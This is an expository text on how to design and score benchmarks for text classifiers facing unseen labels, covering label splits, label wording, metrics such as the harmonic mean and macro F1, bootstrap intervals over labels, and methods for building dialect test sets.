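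On the withheld datasets, the model's accuracy was 58.5% to 80.7% for sentiment, 51.4% to 82.9% for intent and only 13.6% to 28.7% for topic. The topic datasets can be learned, since BERT models trained on each of them scored between 64.1% and 94.8%. Sentiment datasets tend to share label words such as "positive" and "negative", so withholding one of them may not withhold any labels. Topic datasets such as patents and EU laws have their own label lists, but they also differ from the training data in source and style, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the labels. Because UTCD has sentiment, intent and topic datasets in both its training and withheld data, it cannot test a model on a type of task it never trained on. Testing that would require withholding, for example, all six intent datasets.

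### Two halves of Yahoo and two rankings

For *NatCat*, Chu, Stratos and Gimpel (2020) collected millions of texts from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit, along with their categories on those sites. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, to judge whether a category fits a text, then tested both on the two Yahoo halves without training on Yahoo. The table compares their RoBERTa results with those of Yin and colleagues. All figures are percentage accuracy on unseen topics, with all ten topics as candidates.

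| Classifier | Training on Yahoo | Science, education, sports, entertainment and politics unseen | Society, health, computers, business and family unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | the five other topics | 44.3 | 34.9 |
| BERT, trained on entailment first | the five other topics | 52.1 | 45.3 |
| Word2Vec (compares word vectors) | none | 43.3 | 28.1 |
| RoBERTa, trained on NatCat | none | 52.1 | 63.5 |

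BERT did 9.4 points worse when society, health, computers, business and family were unseen. The choice of training labels cannot be the whole reason, because Word2Vec was not trained on Yahoo and still lost 15.2 points. Part of Word2Vec's drop probably comes from the label names. Yin and colleagues point out that "sports" is close to words like "basketball" in Word2Vec's space, and few words are as clearly tied to "Society & Culture".

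But those five topics are not harder for every model, since RoBERTa did 11.4 points better on them. The choice of which half to withhold also changes the ranking. With science, education, sports, entertainment and politics unseen, the entailment model and RoBERTa tie at 52.1%. With the other half unseen, RoBERTa leads by 18.2 points. A benchmark with only one of these splits would have shown either a tie or a RoBERTa lead, depending on which split its designer picked.

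The comparison has weaknesses that Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Yin and colleagues added dictionary definitions to the label names and gave unseen labels a small advantage in scoring. Chu and colleagues did neither, and when they trained their own BERT on five Yahoo topics, it reached only 12.9% and 9.9% on the unseen ones. RoBERTa had also been trained on other texts with the names of the unseen Yahoo topics, so these were not entirely new to it. Almost all the label names in Chu and colleagues' test datasets appear among NatCat's categories, and Stack Exchange is a question site like Yahoo.

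### How near an unseen label is to a seen one

An unseen label is a weaker test if it is close in meaning to a seen one. A classifier trained on baseball posts already knows how people write about teams, players and seasons, so it only has to tell the two sports apart to recognise hockey. A good score on hockey is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar subject. Consistent with this, Clarke and colleagues found that scores were highest on the withheld datasets whose label words overlapped most with those in training. This evidence is confounded, because overlap was also highest for sentiment and lowest for topic, and those tasks differ in other ways.

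A near label is easy to understand but hard to tell apart from its neighbour. In the partially unseen setting, "baseball" is also a candidate label and has had training examples, so classifiers tend to label hockey posts "baseball". RoBERTa's errors after training on NatCat show which Yahoo topics are neighbours. It often labelled health questions "Science & Mathematics", and questions on society and culture "Education & Reference" or "Politics & Government". All three of these neighbours are seen in the split where health and society are unseen, which may partly explain why BERT did badly there.

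In an open-set test, near labels make the task harder because the classifier has to reject texts that resemble those it was trained on. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) measured how much harder in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* When they checked 100 of CLINC-150's out-of-scope messages, only four had anything to do with banking and none with credit cards. They therefore created near out-of-scope examples by withholding five of the 15 intents in each of these two domains, choosing ones that resembled the remaining ten. They also withheld 27 intents from Banking77 at random, which are near anyway because the whole collection is about one bank's services.

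With five training examples per known intent, RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the distant out-of-scope messages in the banking domain and 78.4% of the near ones. On Banking77 it caught 93.9% of the distant messages and 83.1% of the near ones. Shared keywords were not the main cause of the confusion between near intents. Zhang and colleagues withheld the intent "bill due" and kept "bill balance" as a known intent. When they blanked out the five most frequent words that the two had in common, most of the confusion remained. One message was left with little besides "what day" and "my water", and the model still chose "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84.

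How similar a withheld label is to the other candidates at test time also matters. *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (2019) gives the example of a news report on Finnish unemployment from the "jobs" category of the Reuters collection. The model gave little weight to the word "statistical" when the other candidates were retail and price or production indices, since it suits all of them, but the word became useful when they were cocoa, copper, aluminium and reserves.

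Designers have several ways to measure nearness, and each misses something.

- Shared label words are the cheapest measure, and Clarke and colleagues computed them for every pair of training and test datasets. They miss synonyms, such as "film" and "movie".
- Shared vocabulary in the texts can be measured with the weighted Jaccard similarity. With a_w and b_w as the frequencies of word w in two collections, it is Σ min(a_w, b_w) / Σ max(a_w, b_w), which is 1 for identical frequencies and 0 for no common words. Aarab published this figure for every pair of the 22 datasets in BTZSC. Overlap was low between types of task and higher between datasets from the same source, such as Wikipedia. The matrix compares the test datasets with each other, though, and not with the data on which the models trained.
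- Steps in a hierarchy are easy to count where one exists. *Integrating Propositional and Relational Label Side Information for Hierarchical Zero-Shot Image Classification* (2019) uses ImageNet classes within two steps of the 1,000 training classes. One step can be a small difference in one branch and a large one in another.
- Cosine similarity between label descriptions, computed with an embedding model, catches synonyms. It can also rate opposites as near, because "refund accepted" and "refund refused" occur in similar texts.
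- Confusions are the most direct measure. The designer trains a classifier on all the labels and counts how often it mistakes one for another. The result depends on the classifier, and the measure needs labelled examples for every label.

Whichever measure the designer picks, it is useful to report each unseen label's similarity to its nearest seen label and to name that label, because an average over all pairs can hide a single close neighbour.

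### A familiar label in unfamiliar words

A label can also be new in name only. Suppose a classifier was trained on thousands of "weather" examples, and a company that installs it calls the same category "Met Service" or "WTH". The renamed label tests whether the classifier recognises a known category under an unfamiliar name, while a withheld label tests whether it can handle a category missing from training. New categories often have unfamiliar names too, because the company that adds a category also makes up its name. If a benchmark mixes the two, its users cannot tell which one caused an error.

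*Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, November 2026) tests the effect of label wording alone. It compares two releases of Ru-Jev, a 307-million-parameter model trained on thirteen Russian-language tasks. The model receives the list of labels with each request and scores each pair of text and label separately, like an entailment model. The older release was trained mostly on one or two forms of each label, and the newer one on several forms of many labels, including English names spelled in Cyrillic.

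The test used 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each belonging to one of 18 categories such as alarms, weather or news. The requests stayed the same throughout, and only the names of the 18 categories changed. There were ten vocabularies:

- the English names and the ordinary Russian words, both of which occur in the training data of both releases and served as controls;
- Russian phrases, which only the newer release had seen for all the categories;
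- English-derived jargon in Cyrillic, department names, descriptive sentences and office slang ("the forecaster" for weather, "reveille" for alarms);
- code identifiers such as ALARM_SCN, three-letter abbreviations, and opaque codes, which are letters with no stated meaning.

For eight of the vocabularies, each request came once with five candidate labels and once with all 18, so random guessing would score 20% and 5.6% respectively. Code identifiers and abbreviations came with five candidates only.

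Beskorovainyi also compared each label with every label string in both releases' training data, looking for exact matches and for cases where one string begins with the other. Three jargon labels (audio, news and weather) exactly matched strings in the newer release's training data, and four more partly overlapped. The strictest jargon test therefore kept 11 labels and 625 requests. The table uses the strictest set available for each vocabulary and gives accuracy in per cent.

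| Vocabulary | Labels scored | 5 candidates, older release | 5 candidates, newer release | 18 candidates, older release | 18 candidates, newer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names (control) | 18 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| Department names | 18 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Descriptive sentences | 18 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| English-derived jargon | 11 | 55.0 | 78.6 | 32.8 | 47.0 |
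| Office slang | 14 | 59.5 | 76.1 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| Abbreviations | 17 | 42.0 | 36.0 | not scored | not scored |
| Opaque codes | 9 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

The wording of the labels affected scores more than the choice of release. With five candidates and all 18 labels, the older release scored 95.7% on the English names and 26.5% on the opaque codes, for the same requests and categories. A benchmark with only the English names would have shown a gap of half a percentage point between the two releases.

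The newer release did better on every vocabulary made of words, most clearly on jargon, but worse on abbreviations. On opaque codes, performance improved only from below chance to about chance. The gain also depended on the number of candidates, though not always in the same direction. On department names, it rose from 3.4 points with five candidates to 10.1 with 18, but on slang, with all 18 labels, it fell from 13.2 to 4.8.

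Several of these differences came largely from one label, "qa", for general questions. It was the right answer for 106 of the 1,000 requests. With slang labels and 18 candidates, the older release chose it four times and the newer one 79 times. The newer release got 48 more requests right overall but 62 more on "qa", so it got 14 fewer right on the other 17 labels. "qa" also accounted for 52 of the 58 additional errors behind the loss on abbreviations. To correct for a general preference for or against a label, Beskorovainyi then fitted a constant for each label and added it to that label's score. With this correction, the loss on abbreviations disappeared and the slang gain with five candidates shrank from 13.2 to 6.6 points, while the jargon gain fell only from 22.2 to 18.2 points.

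It is less certain how far the jargon result generalises. Beskorovainyi added the Cyrillic spellings to training because an intermediate version had not improved on jargon, so the test was not blind. The result shows that the model carried a familiar kind of respelling over to labels that had never had it in training. Two training runs that lacked those spellings by mistake scored between 58.8% and 61.9% on jargon, close to the older release's 63.3%, and a second full run of the newer recipe reproduced most of the gain. But the releases also differ in other ways, and 18 labels are a small sample. Resampling the labels as well as the requests gives a 95% interval of −4 to +38 points for the 14.2-point gain on strict jargon with 18 candidates.

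Higher accuracy did not always make the model safer to rely on. On jargon with 18 candidates, errors made with more than 80% confidence rose from 79 to 109 per 1,000 requests. On two datasets that neither release was trained on, accuracy rose on one and fell on the other. The experiment covers a single task in Russian, and all the vocabularies come from Beskorovainyi's project or AI agents working in it, not from a company's actual list.

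### What a benchmark should publish about its labels

With the following details, a reader can judge a score on unseen labels and another researcher can repeat the test.

- The names of all seen and unseen labels. Yin and colleagues print the topics in each half, and Zhang and colleagues print all 27 banking intents they withheld. A random seed is not a substitute, because a change elsewhere in the code can alter the draw, as happened to Beskorovainyi's data splits.
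- The rule that produced the list, the number of draws, and the score for each draw. An average of 44.3% and 34.9% would hide the difference that matters most.
- For each unseen label, the number of test texts, the score, and the nearest seen label with the measure used to find it. A per-label table would expose a case like "qa" at once.
- The scores of simple methods on the same split. Word2Vec shows how hard the topics are before any training, and a classifier that always answers "unknown" shows how much of an open-set F1 comes from the share of unknown texts.
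- The exact wording of every label, the number of candidates per text, and the result of comparing the label strings with those in training. At least one other wording should be in the test.
- What the designers know about the models' earlier training. Aarab left out models whose documentation lists the BTZSC datasets as training targets, but warns that overlap with undocumented pretraining text may remain.

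## Scoring a test on unseen labels

In the partially unseen setting, a classifier can do very well on the seen labels while hardly ever choosing an unseen one, so overall accuracy alone is not enough.

### Seen accuracy, unseen accuracy and the harmonic mean

Let S be the accuracy on test texts whose correct label is seen, and U the accuracy on texts whose correct label is unseen, with all labels as candidates in both cases. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation of image classifiers, computes the accuracy for each label first and then averages over the labels, so that a label with many examples doesn't dominate. It combines S and U with the harmonic mean:

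H = 2SU / (S + U)

Suppose classifier A has S = 0.90 and U = 0.30, and classifier B has S = 0.65 and U = 0.55. S and U average 0.60 for both classifiers, but their harmonic mean is 0.54 / 1.20 = 0.45 for A and 0.715 / 1.20, or about 0.60, for B. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero if the classifier never gets an unseen label right.

Overall accuracy depends on the share of test texts that have seen labels. If 90% do, A scores 0.84 and B only 0.64. A company might reasonably prefer A if a tenth of its messages have new intents. H gives seen and unseen labels equal weight whatever their share of the messages, so a benchmark should report S and U as well.

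S and U count only the texts that belong to a label, and ignore texts that the classifier wrongly adds to it. The F1 score counts both kinds of error. With TP as the texts correctly given a label, FP as those wrongly given it and FN as those that should have had it but did not,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the average of this score over all labels. Micro-averaging instead weights labels by their number of texts, and large categories can easily dominate it, as Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*.

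For example, an assistant might be trained on "book flight" and "check weather" and then have "play music" added to its list of intents. A test with invented numbers has 100 messages for each intent.

| Correct label | Labelled "book flight" | Labelled "check weather" | Labelled "play music" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book flight | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| check weather | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0.70 |
| play music | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0.33 |

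Here S is 0.95, U is 0.20, H is 0.33 and macro F1 is 0.65. Seen accuracy is high, but 70 of the 170 messages that the classifier labels "check weather" are music requests. Only the F1 of 0.70 for "check weather" reflects the effect of these errors on a seen label.

### Why classifiers favour seen labels

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) measured this tendency in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*. One of their tests used photographs of 50 kinds of animal, 40 seen and 10 unseen. A method called SynC, which builds a classifier for an unseen animal from a list of its attributes, identified 73.4% of the unseen animals when only those ten were candidates. With all 50 as candidates it identified 0.4%, while its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. Another method, ConSE, fell from 63.7% to 9.5% on the unseen animals.

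"Accuracy on unseen labels" can mean two different things, depending on whether the seen labels are among the candidates. The choice also changed the ranking of methods, with SynC ahead when the candidates were only the ten unseen labels and ConSE ahead when they were all 50 labels. Yin and colleagues include all the labels as candidates in their benchmark, and they point out that an earlier study of intents included only the unseen ones.

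Chao and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing counterexamples. The assistant's training data contain no music requests, so it never learns to give "check weather" a low score on a music request.

Differences in scale add to the problem. *CAST* (2026), a method for images, fits the weights of seen labels to labelled examples and calculates those of unseen labels from descriptions. The resulting scores are on different scales, so a direct comparison systematically favours the seen labels. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026), a study of handwritten words, describes the bias as persistent.

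### Adding a constant to the unseen labels

Chao and colleagues proposed a simple correction called calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen label. Adding γ to every unseen label has the same effect:

predicted label = the label y with the highest z_y + γ · [y ∈ Y_u]

The bracket is 1 for an unseen label and 0 for a seen one. Suppose the test has four music requests and four requests for flights or weather, and "play music" is the unseen label. For each message, the lead is the score of the highest-scoring seen label minus the score of "play music". The leads are 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.6 for the music requests, and 1.2, 2.4, 3.5 and 5.0 for the others. The classifier answers "play music" whenever the lead is smaller than γ. If the highest-scoring seen label is always correct for the flight and weather requests, the results are as follows.

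| γ | S | U | Ordinary mean | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Chao and colleagues plot S against U for every value of γ and use the area under the curve, which is at most 1, to compare methods without choosing one γ. On the animals, SynC had an area of 0.583 and ConSE 0.428, although ConSE ranked higher at γ = 0. SynC had learned more about the unseen animals, but at γ = 0 its scores for the seen ones were too high for this to show.

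Two methods can also have nearly equal areas but different curves. On the much larger ImageNet collection, SynC and ConSE had areas of 0.044 and 0.042, but their curves crossed. Someone who needs high accuracy on seen labels would therefore have reason to choose a different method from someone who needs new labels recognised.

A working system needs a single γ. Chao and colleagues interpret it as a prior belief about how likely a text is to have an unseen label. If the scores are log-probabilities, a γ of 1 multiplies the odds of each unseen label against each seen one by e (about 2.7). The best γ therefore depends on how many texts with new labels will arrive, and so does the best threshold for rejecting unknown texts.

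### Where the constant comes from

Yin and colleagues used a similar rule in 2019. If their entailment model accepted both a seen and an unseen label for a text, they chose the seen label only if its probability was at least 0.05 higher. They tuned this margin on a validation set with 6,000 labelled texts for each of the ten Yahoo topics, so 30,000 of its texts had labels that were supposed to be unseen.

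The margin sets how far the classifier favours unseen labels as a group, and U can depend heavily on it, even though a single number can't give the classifier the meaning of "sports". A company that has just added the label "play music" has no labelled music requests to tune the margin on. For BTZSC, Aarab defines zero-shot as using no labelled examples from the tasks for training or model selection, and tuning the margin on unseen labels breaks the second condition.

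Chu and colleagues declined to tune on unseen labels for this reason. That may be one cause of the gap between their BERT and Yin and colleagues' BERT on Yahoo. In one of the two splits, both scored about 73% on seen topics, but H was 21.9 for Chu and colleagues and 55.0 for Yin and colleagues. The label wording and the amount of training data also differed. On the emotion and emergency datasets, Chu and colleagues did about as well on unseen labels without a margin, and did better in one emotion split, with an F1 of 20.3 against 14.2.

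Designers can avoid the problem by tuning on seen labels that they temporarily treat as unseen. Chao and colleagues divide the seen labels into five groups. With 75 seen intents, each group would have 15, and the procedure would run like this:

1. Set aside 20% of the texts of every intent.
2. Train on the remaining 80% of the texts from four groups, which cover 60 intents.
3. Measure S on the 20% set aside from those four groups, and U on the 80% from the fifth group, whose 15 intents the classifier has not seen.
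4. Repeat until each group has been the unseen one, and choose the settings with the best average result.

For most methods, tuning on the area under the curve in this way gave better results than tuning seen and unseen accuracy separately. For one version of SynC on the animals, it raised the area from 0.551 to 0.583. The designer can choose γ in the same way, but that value will suit the real unseen labels only if they differ from the seen ones about as much as the seen ones differ from each other, so a γ tuned on banking intents may be wrong for a music intent.

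### Chance levels and the number of candidates

With K candidate labels, random guessing is right 1/K of the time. That is 50% for positive and negative reviews, 10% for the Yahoo topics and 1.3% for the 77 intents of Banking77. An accuracy of 45% is therefore worse than guessing on the reviews but about 35 times the rate of guessing on the intents.

Macro F1 has a different floor for a classifier that always gives the same answer. If all K labels are equally common, that classifier has an F1 of 2 / (K + 1) on one label and zero on the rest, so its macro F1 is

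2 / (K(K + 1))

A classifier that always chooses the same label has a macro F1 of 0.33 with two equally common labels and 0.10 with four. Comparing a method's score with these values helps to spot a broken method. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of turning a language model's word probabilities into a choice of label. On AG News, which has four topics, one of them had a macro F1 of 10.0 out of 100 with each of three models, the same score as choosing one topic every time.

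A common correction for chance is the form of Cohen's kappa for equally common labels, where A is accuracy:

(A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Correcting for chance puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1, but it does not make scores from different label sets comparable. In the Russian label-wording experiment, the older release scored 64.8% on slang labels with five candidates and 42.8% with all 18. The corrected scores are 0.56 and 0.39, although the model, the messages and the labels were the same. Additional candidates lower the score because some are plausible wrong answers, and the correction accounts only for random guessing.

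The number of labels is not a reliable guide to difficulty either. Llama 3.1 8B, using the best method in *Mitigating Label Length Bias*, had a macro F1 of 23.3 on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, and 53.3 on CLINC-150, which has 150 intents. Neighbouring grades of sentiment are hard to tell apart, while many intents have little in common. Averages over datasets with different label sets, such as BTZSC's overall score, can help rank models tested on the same datasets, but they do not predict accuracy on a new list of labels.

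### Why the number of labels matters more than the number of texts

A test on unseen labels is meant to predict how well a classifier will do on the next new label. Testing it on 10,000 hockey posts measures very precisely how well it recognises hockey, but gives only one observation of how well it handles new labels.

Survey statisticians express this with the design effect. Anglin applies it to texts by the same author, and it works the same way for texts with the same label. If each label has B texts, the design effect is

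1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between labels. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. Suppose a test has ten unseen labels with 100 texts each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 20.8, so the 1,000 texts are worth 48. At 50% accuracy the 95% interval is about ±14 points, compared with ±3 if the 1,000 texts were independent. With 1,000 texts per label, the 10,000 texts are worth 50. Collecting ten times as many texts has achieved almost nothing, whereas 20 labels with 100 texts each narrow the interval to about ±10 points, and 80 labels to about ±5.

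Real tests often have very few unseen labels. *Label-semantics Aware Generative Approach for Domain-Agnostic Multilabel Classification* (2025) reports an average macro F1 of 70.61 for its zero-shot test, compared with 83.45 after full training, but each dataset had only four or five unseen labels. With so few labels, the zero-shot score is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula, by drawing many new test sets from the old one. The version for unseen labels has two stages. With ten unseen labels:

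1. Draw ten labels at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each label drawn, draw texts with replacement from that label's texts, as many as it originally had.
3. Calculate the score on the resulting set.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, sort the scores and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

To compare two classifiers, the program scores both on each draw and calculates the difference. The interval is wide with few labels because the set can change considerably from draw to draw. Suppose five unseen labels have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.54. One draw may contain the best label twice and omit the worst, for an average of 0.70. Another may contain each of the two worst labels twice and the 0.6 label once, for an average of 0.28.

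With few labels, even these wide intervals can be too narrow. *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024), a statistics study of grouped data, found that with 15 groups, intervals from a bootstrap over groups contained the true value slightly less than 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%. It cites advice that 20 to 50 groups may be necessary. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling people and then their texts produced intervals that contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for resampling people alone. Both methods added an invented person with one right and one wrong answer, which prevents overly narrow intervals when scores are near 100%.

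Grouping can also affect comparisons on large tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Accounting for the subjects made it harder to tell apart neighbouring models in the top ten, mainly for three pairs.

Bootstrapping cannot correct for a poor choice of labels, such as one in which every unseen label is close to a seen one.

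### Two releases on three unseen datasets

Beskorovainyi also tested the two releases of Ru-Jev, the Russian model from the label-wording experiment, on datasets that neither release had trained on. One has 1,000 news headlines on six topics, and another has 1,000 texts that each express one of five emotions. The newer release scored 8.4 points lower than the older one on the headlines and 5.6 points higher on the emotion texts.

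Much of the loss on headlines came from a preference for one label. The newer release answered "politics" 318 times, although only 166 headlines were political, while the older release did so 232 times. It also recognised only 44.8% of the economy headlines, down from 73.0%. Beskorovainyi therefore applied the correction from the label-wording experiment, one constant b_y for each label, and fitted it together with a temperature T that scales all the scores s_y:

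p(y | x) is proportional to exp(s_y / T + b_y)

The temperature alone can't change which label ranks first, but the constants can. They work like γ, but each label has its own value instead of sharing one across the unseen group. Beskorovainyi fitted them on half the texts, tested on the other half and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Correction | Older release | Newer release | Difference in points |
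|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | none | 65.2 | 56.8 | −8.4 |
| Headlines | one constant per label | 67.3 | 64.0 | −3.4 |
| Emotions | none | 45.5 | 51.1 | +5.6 |
| Emotions | one constant per label | 55.6 | 57.1 | +1.4 |

Both differences shrank by more than half. On emotions, the constants raised the older release's score by 10.1 points, almost twice the original difference between the releases. The remaining gap on headlines has a 95% interval of −6.0 to −0.6 points when the bootstrap resamples only texts, and −6.7 to +0.1 when it also resamples labels. The second interval is unreliable because there are only six labels. Part of the gap may still be real, since the newer release continued to confuse politics with the economy.

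The constants come from 500 texts labelled with the same labels being tested, so the corrected scores are not zero-shot. Beskorovainyi calls them adapted results. The constants also reflect how common each label is in the dataset, so they might not suit a news site with a different mix of topics.

The third dataset has 990 scientific texts under ten subject headings. After the correction, the newer release was 9.1 points ahead on it. The interval over labels, 1.0 to 18.4 points, is more than twice as wide as the interval over texts, 5.9 to 12.5 points. Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. A second run of the older release's training recipe did better than the first, and the two runs differed by a median of 7.0 points over 20 random sets of ten headings.

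Beskorovainyi compared ten checkpoints, which are saved states of a model from different runs or points in training, on the three datasets. A different checkpoint scored best on each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.17 between headlines and emotions, −0.18 between headlines and scientific texts, and −0.41 between emotions and scientific texts. Before scoring the scientific texts, Beskorovainyi had decided to count a ranking as consistent only if the correlation reached 0.5. None of the 20 random sets of headings gave a correlation that high either.

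Choosing a checkpoint by its score on one unseen dataset would therefore not have helped on the other two. Chu and colleagues had a related problem. Their category classifiers generally did worse on new tasks after training on 300,000 examples than after 100,000. Without labelled texts from the new task, a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

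## Building a dialect test set

Test texts for unseen labels come from the same collection as the training data, but designers often have to find, write or generate texts for an unseen dialect because most labelled collections contain only the standard variety. The method they use affects the size of the dialect gap.

### Spelling, vocabulary and grammar

Dialects can differ from the standard variety in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. According to *VALUE*, a benchmark for African American English (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), speakers may write "wit" for "with", use "paper" for "money", and say "We better than before" where standard American English has "We are better than before".

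Spelling changes tend to break words into more pieces. In the German question about rain from Srivastava and Chiang, Llama-2 splits the standard version into four pieces (Reg, net, es, heute) and the South Tyrolean version into five (Reg, nt, s, he, inte), although the dialect version has one word fewer. "Heute" appears as a single piece many times in the training data. The pieces "he" and "inte" also occur in unrelated words, so the model has to infer from context that together they mean "today".

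Srivastava and Chiang counted pieces in texts that exist in both a standard variety and a dialect.

| Language | Pieces per word, standard | Pieces per word, dialect | Characters per piece, standard | Characters per piece, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.78 | 1.88 | 3.29 | 2.82 |
| Italian | 1.82 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.46 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Llama-2 already splits standard Arabic into almost single letters, so a dialect spelling can hardly break it up further. The number of pieces per word misses the differences in vocabulary and word forms between Arabic dialects and the standard. It also doesn't clearly separate dialect from random typing errors. When Srivastava and Chiang corrupted a quarter of the words in the standard texts, German rose to 1.96 pieces per word and Italian to 1.98, much like real dialect. A test set full of typing errors therefore imitates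 the way dialect words split into pieces, but not a dialect's vocabulary or grammar.

### Five ways to obtain the texts

| Method | Authenticity | Does the correct label survive? | Is there a standard version of each text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting natural posts | High, if the writers really use the dialect | Nothing to carry over; the texts need labels of their own | No |
| Translation by speakers | Real wording, but the content comes from the original | Usually | Yes |
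| Grammar rules | Real features, often too many per sentence | Usually, unless the label depends on grammar | Yes |
| Translation by a language model | Fluent, but possibly a caricature | Usually, though the model may add or drop details | Yes |
| Pooling existing datasets | As good as each dataset | Yes, but the datasets may define labels differently | Only if the original dataset had one |

Writing each test message in both the standard variety and the dialect makes a gap in accuracy much easier to interpret, because otherwise the dialect messages might simply be harder. The German intent test has the same 500 messages in each variety. The classifier got 471 of them right in standard German and 338 in South Tyrolean, so it got at least 133 right in standard German but wrong in South Tyrolean. A designer can read those messages and look for the cause.

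One way to build a dialect test set is to collect natural posts. For *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the United Kingdom. They used the reviewers' star ratings as sentiment labels, so no annotator had to guess what an Indian or Australian writer meant. But the mix of ratings also differs between countries. Five-star reviews make up 61% of the British reviews and 49% of the Indian ones, so a classifier that leans towards "positive" would look better on British English for that reason alone.

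**Translation by speakers.** A translated test set keeps the labels of the original texts, which saves annotation work but can make labels wrong if translation changes a text's meaning. Suppose a sentiment classifier has 90% accuracy in both varieties, and translation reverses the true sentiment of 5% of the texts while their labels stay the same. Measured accuracy on the dialect is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, four points lower even though the classifier is equally good in both. Human translators are the best protection against this because they understand the text. They still tend to follow the original sentence, so the result may be something no speaker would write on their own.

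VALUE converts seven English tasks, including SST-2, into African American English with rules for 11 grammatical features. A program identifies each sentence's parts of speech and structure, then applies a rule where its conditions hold. For example, the rule for double negation turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but only if the object is an indefinite noun.

VALUE also replaces words, using a list that Ziems and colleagues learned from Twitter posts. They trained word vectors on the posts and started from a seed list S of known pairs of standard and dialect words, with vectors x_i and y_i. The average difference gives a direction in the vector space that stands for the change of variety:

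c = (1 / |S|) · Σ (x_i − y_i)

They ranked other word pairs by the cosine between c and the difference of the pair's vectors, and kept the 2,460 pairs above a threshold. After they removed pairs whose words had different meanings, such as "mom" and "gramps", 1,988 remained.

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extends the grammar rules to 50 English dialects but leaves out vocabulary, because no general rules describe it. It implements 189 of the 235 features in eWAVE, an atlas of varieties of English compiled by 87 linguists. The program applies an obligatory feature every time, a feature of medium frequency 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. One rule forms a passive, as in Singapore English, from the subject, "give", the person or thing responsible and the plain verb, so "The cat was bitten by the dog" becomes "The cat give the dog bite".

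Rules let a tester add one dialect feature at a time and see which one causes errors, but their mistakes accumulate when several rules change the same sentence. Native speakers judged individual rules to be right more than 81% of the time, and 55 rules to be right every time. Whole sentences were right less often. In a question-answering test, 82.7% of the changed questions were acceptable in Chicano English, but only 66.1% were in Indian English, which has more features per sentence. If eight independent changes are each right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time.

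The density of dialect features in rule-made questions also exaggerates the gap between dialect and standard English. On Indian English, BERT's F1 was 6.4 points below its standard English score with the rule-made questions, and 4.9 points below after speakers corrected them. Ziems and colleagues had expected this, because the rules may insert more features than some speakers use.

Some labels cannot be carried over when a sentence's grammar changes. One task in VALUE is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and its data deliberately includes ungrammatical sentences. Ziems and colleagues made no speaker-checked version of this task because it is unclear how to translate an ungrammatical standard sentence into an ungrammatical dialect sentence. Safety labels may have a similar problem. VALUE's word list includes "bigass" as a replacement for "huge", and a list of offensive words could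 flag "bigass" but not "huge".

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to translate 12 English test sets, including SST-2, into African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and colloquial Singaporean English. The prompt contained three example translations for each dialect, taken from eWAVE. Native speakers rated 120 randomly chosen translations on a scale from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 6.19 (Singaporean) to 6.45 (Indian) for faithfulness to the meaning, and from 6.11 to 6.62 for fluency.

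These ratings are good, but an average over 120 texts can't show how many labels changed among the thousands of texts that nobody checked. Some of the other evidence is circular. GPT-4o graded the fluency of its own translations, and it was also one of the five models that Gupta and colleagues then tested on them. A model may do better on its own version of Jamaican English than on what Jamaicans write.

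Older translation models were less faithful. For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues tried a style-transfer model, which produced more varied text than the rules did. They kept the rules because the model invented some details and dropped others, which could change the right answer.

Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) built *DIALECTBENCH* by pooling existing dialect datasets, which they found by searching ten years of research papers and online repositories. It covers 10 tasks and 281 varieties in 40 groups of related varieties. Apart from renaming the varieties, they mostly left the datasets as published. For natural language inference, they translated an English test set.

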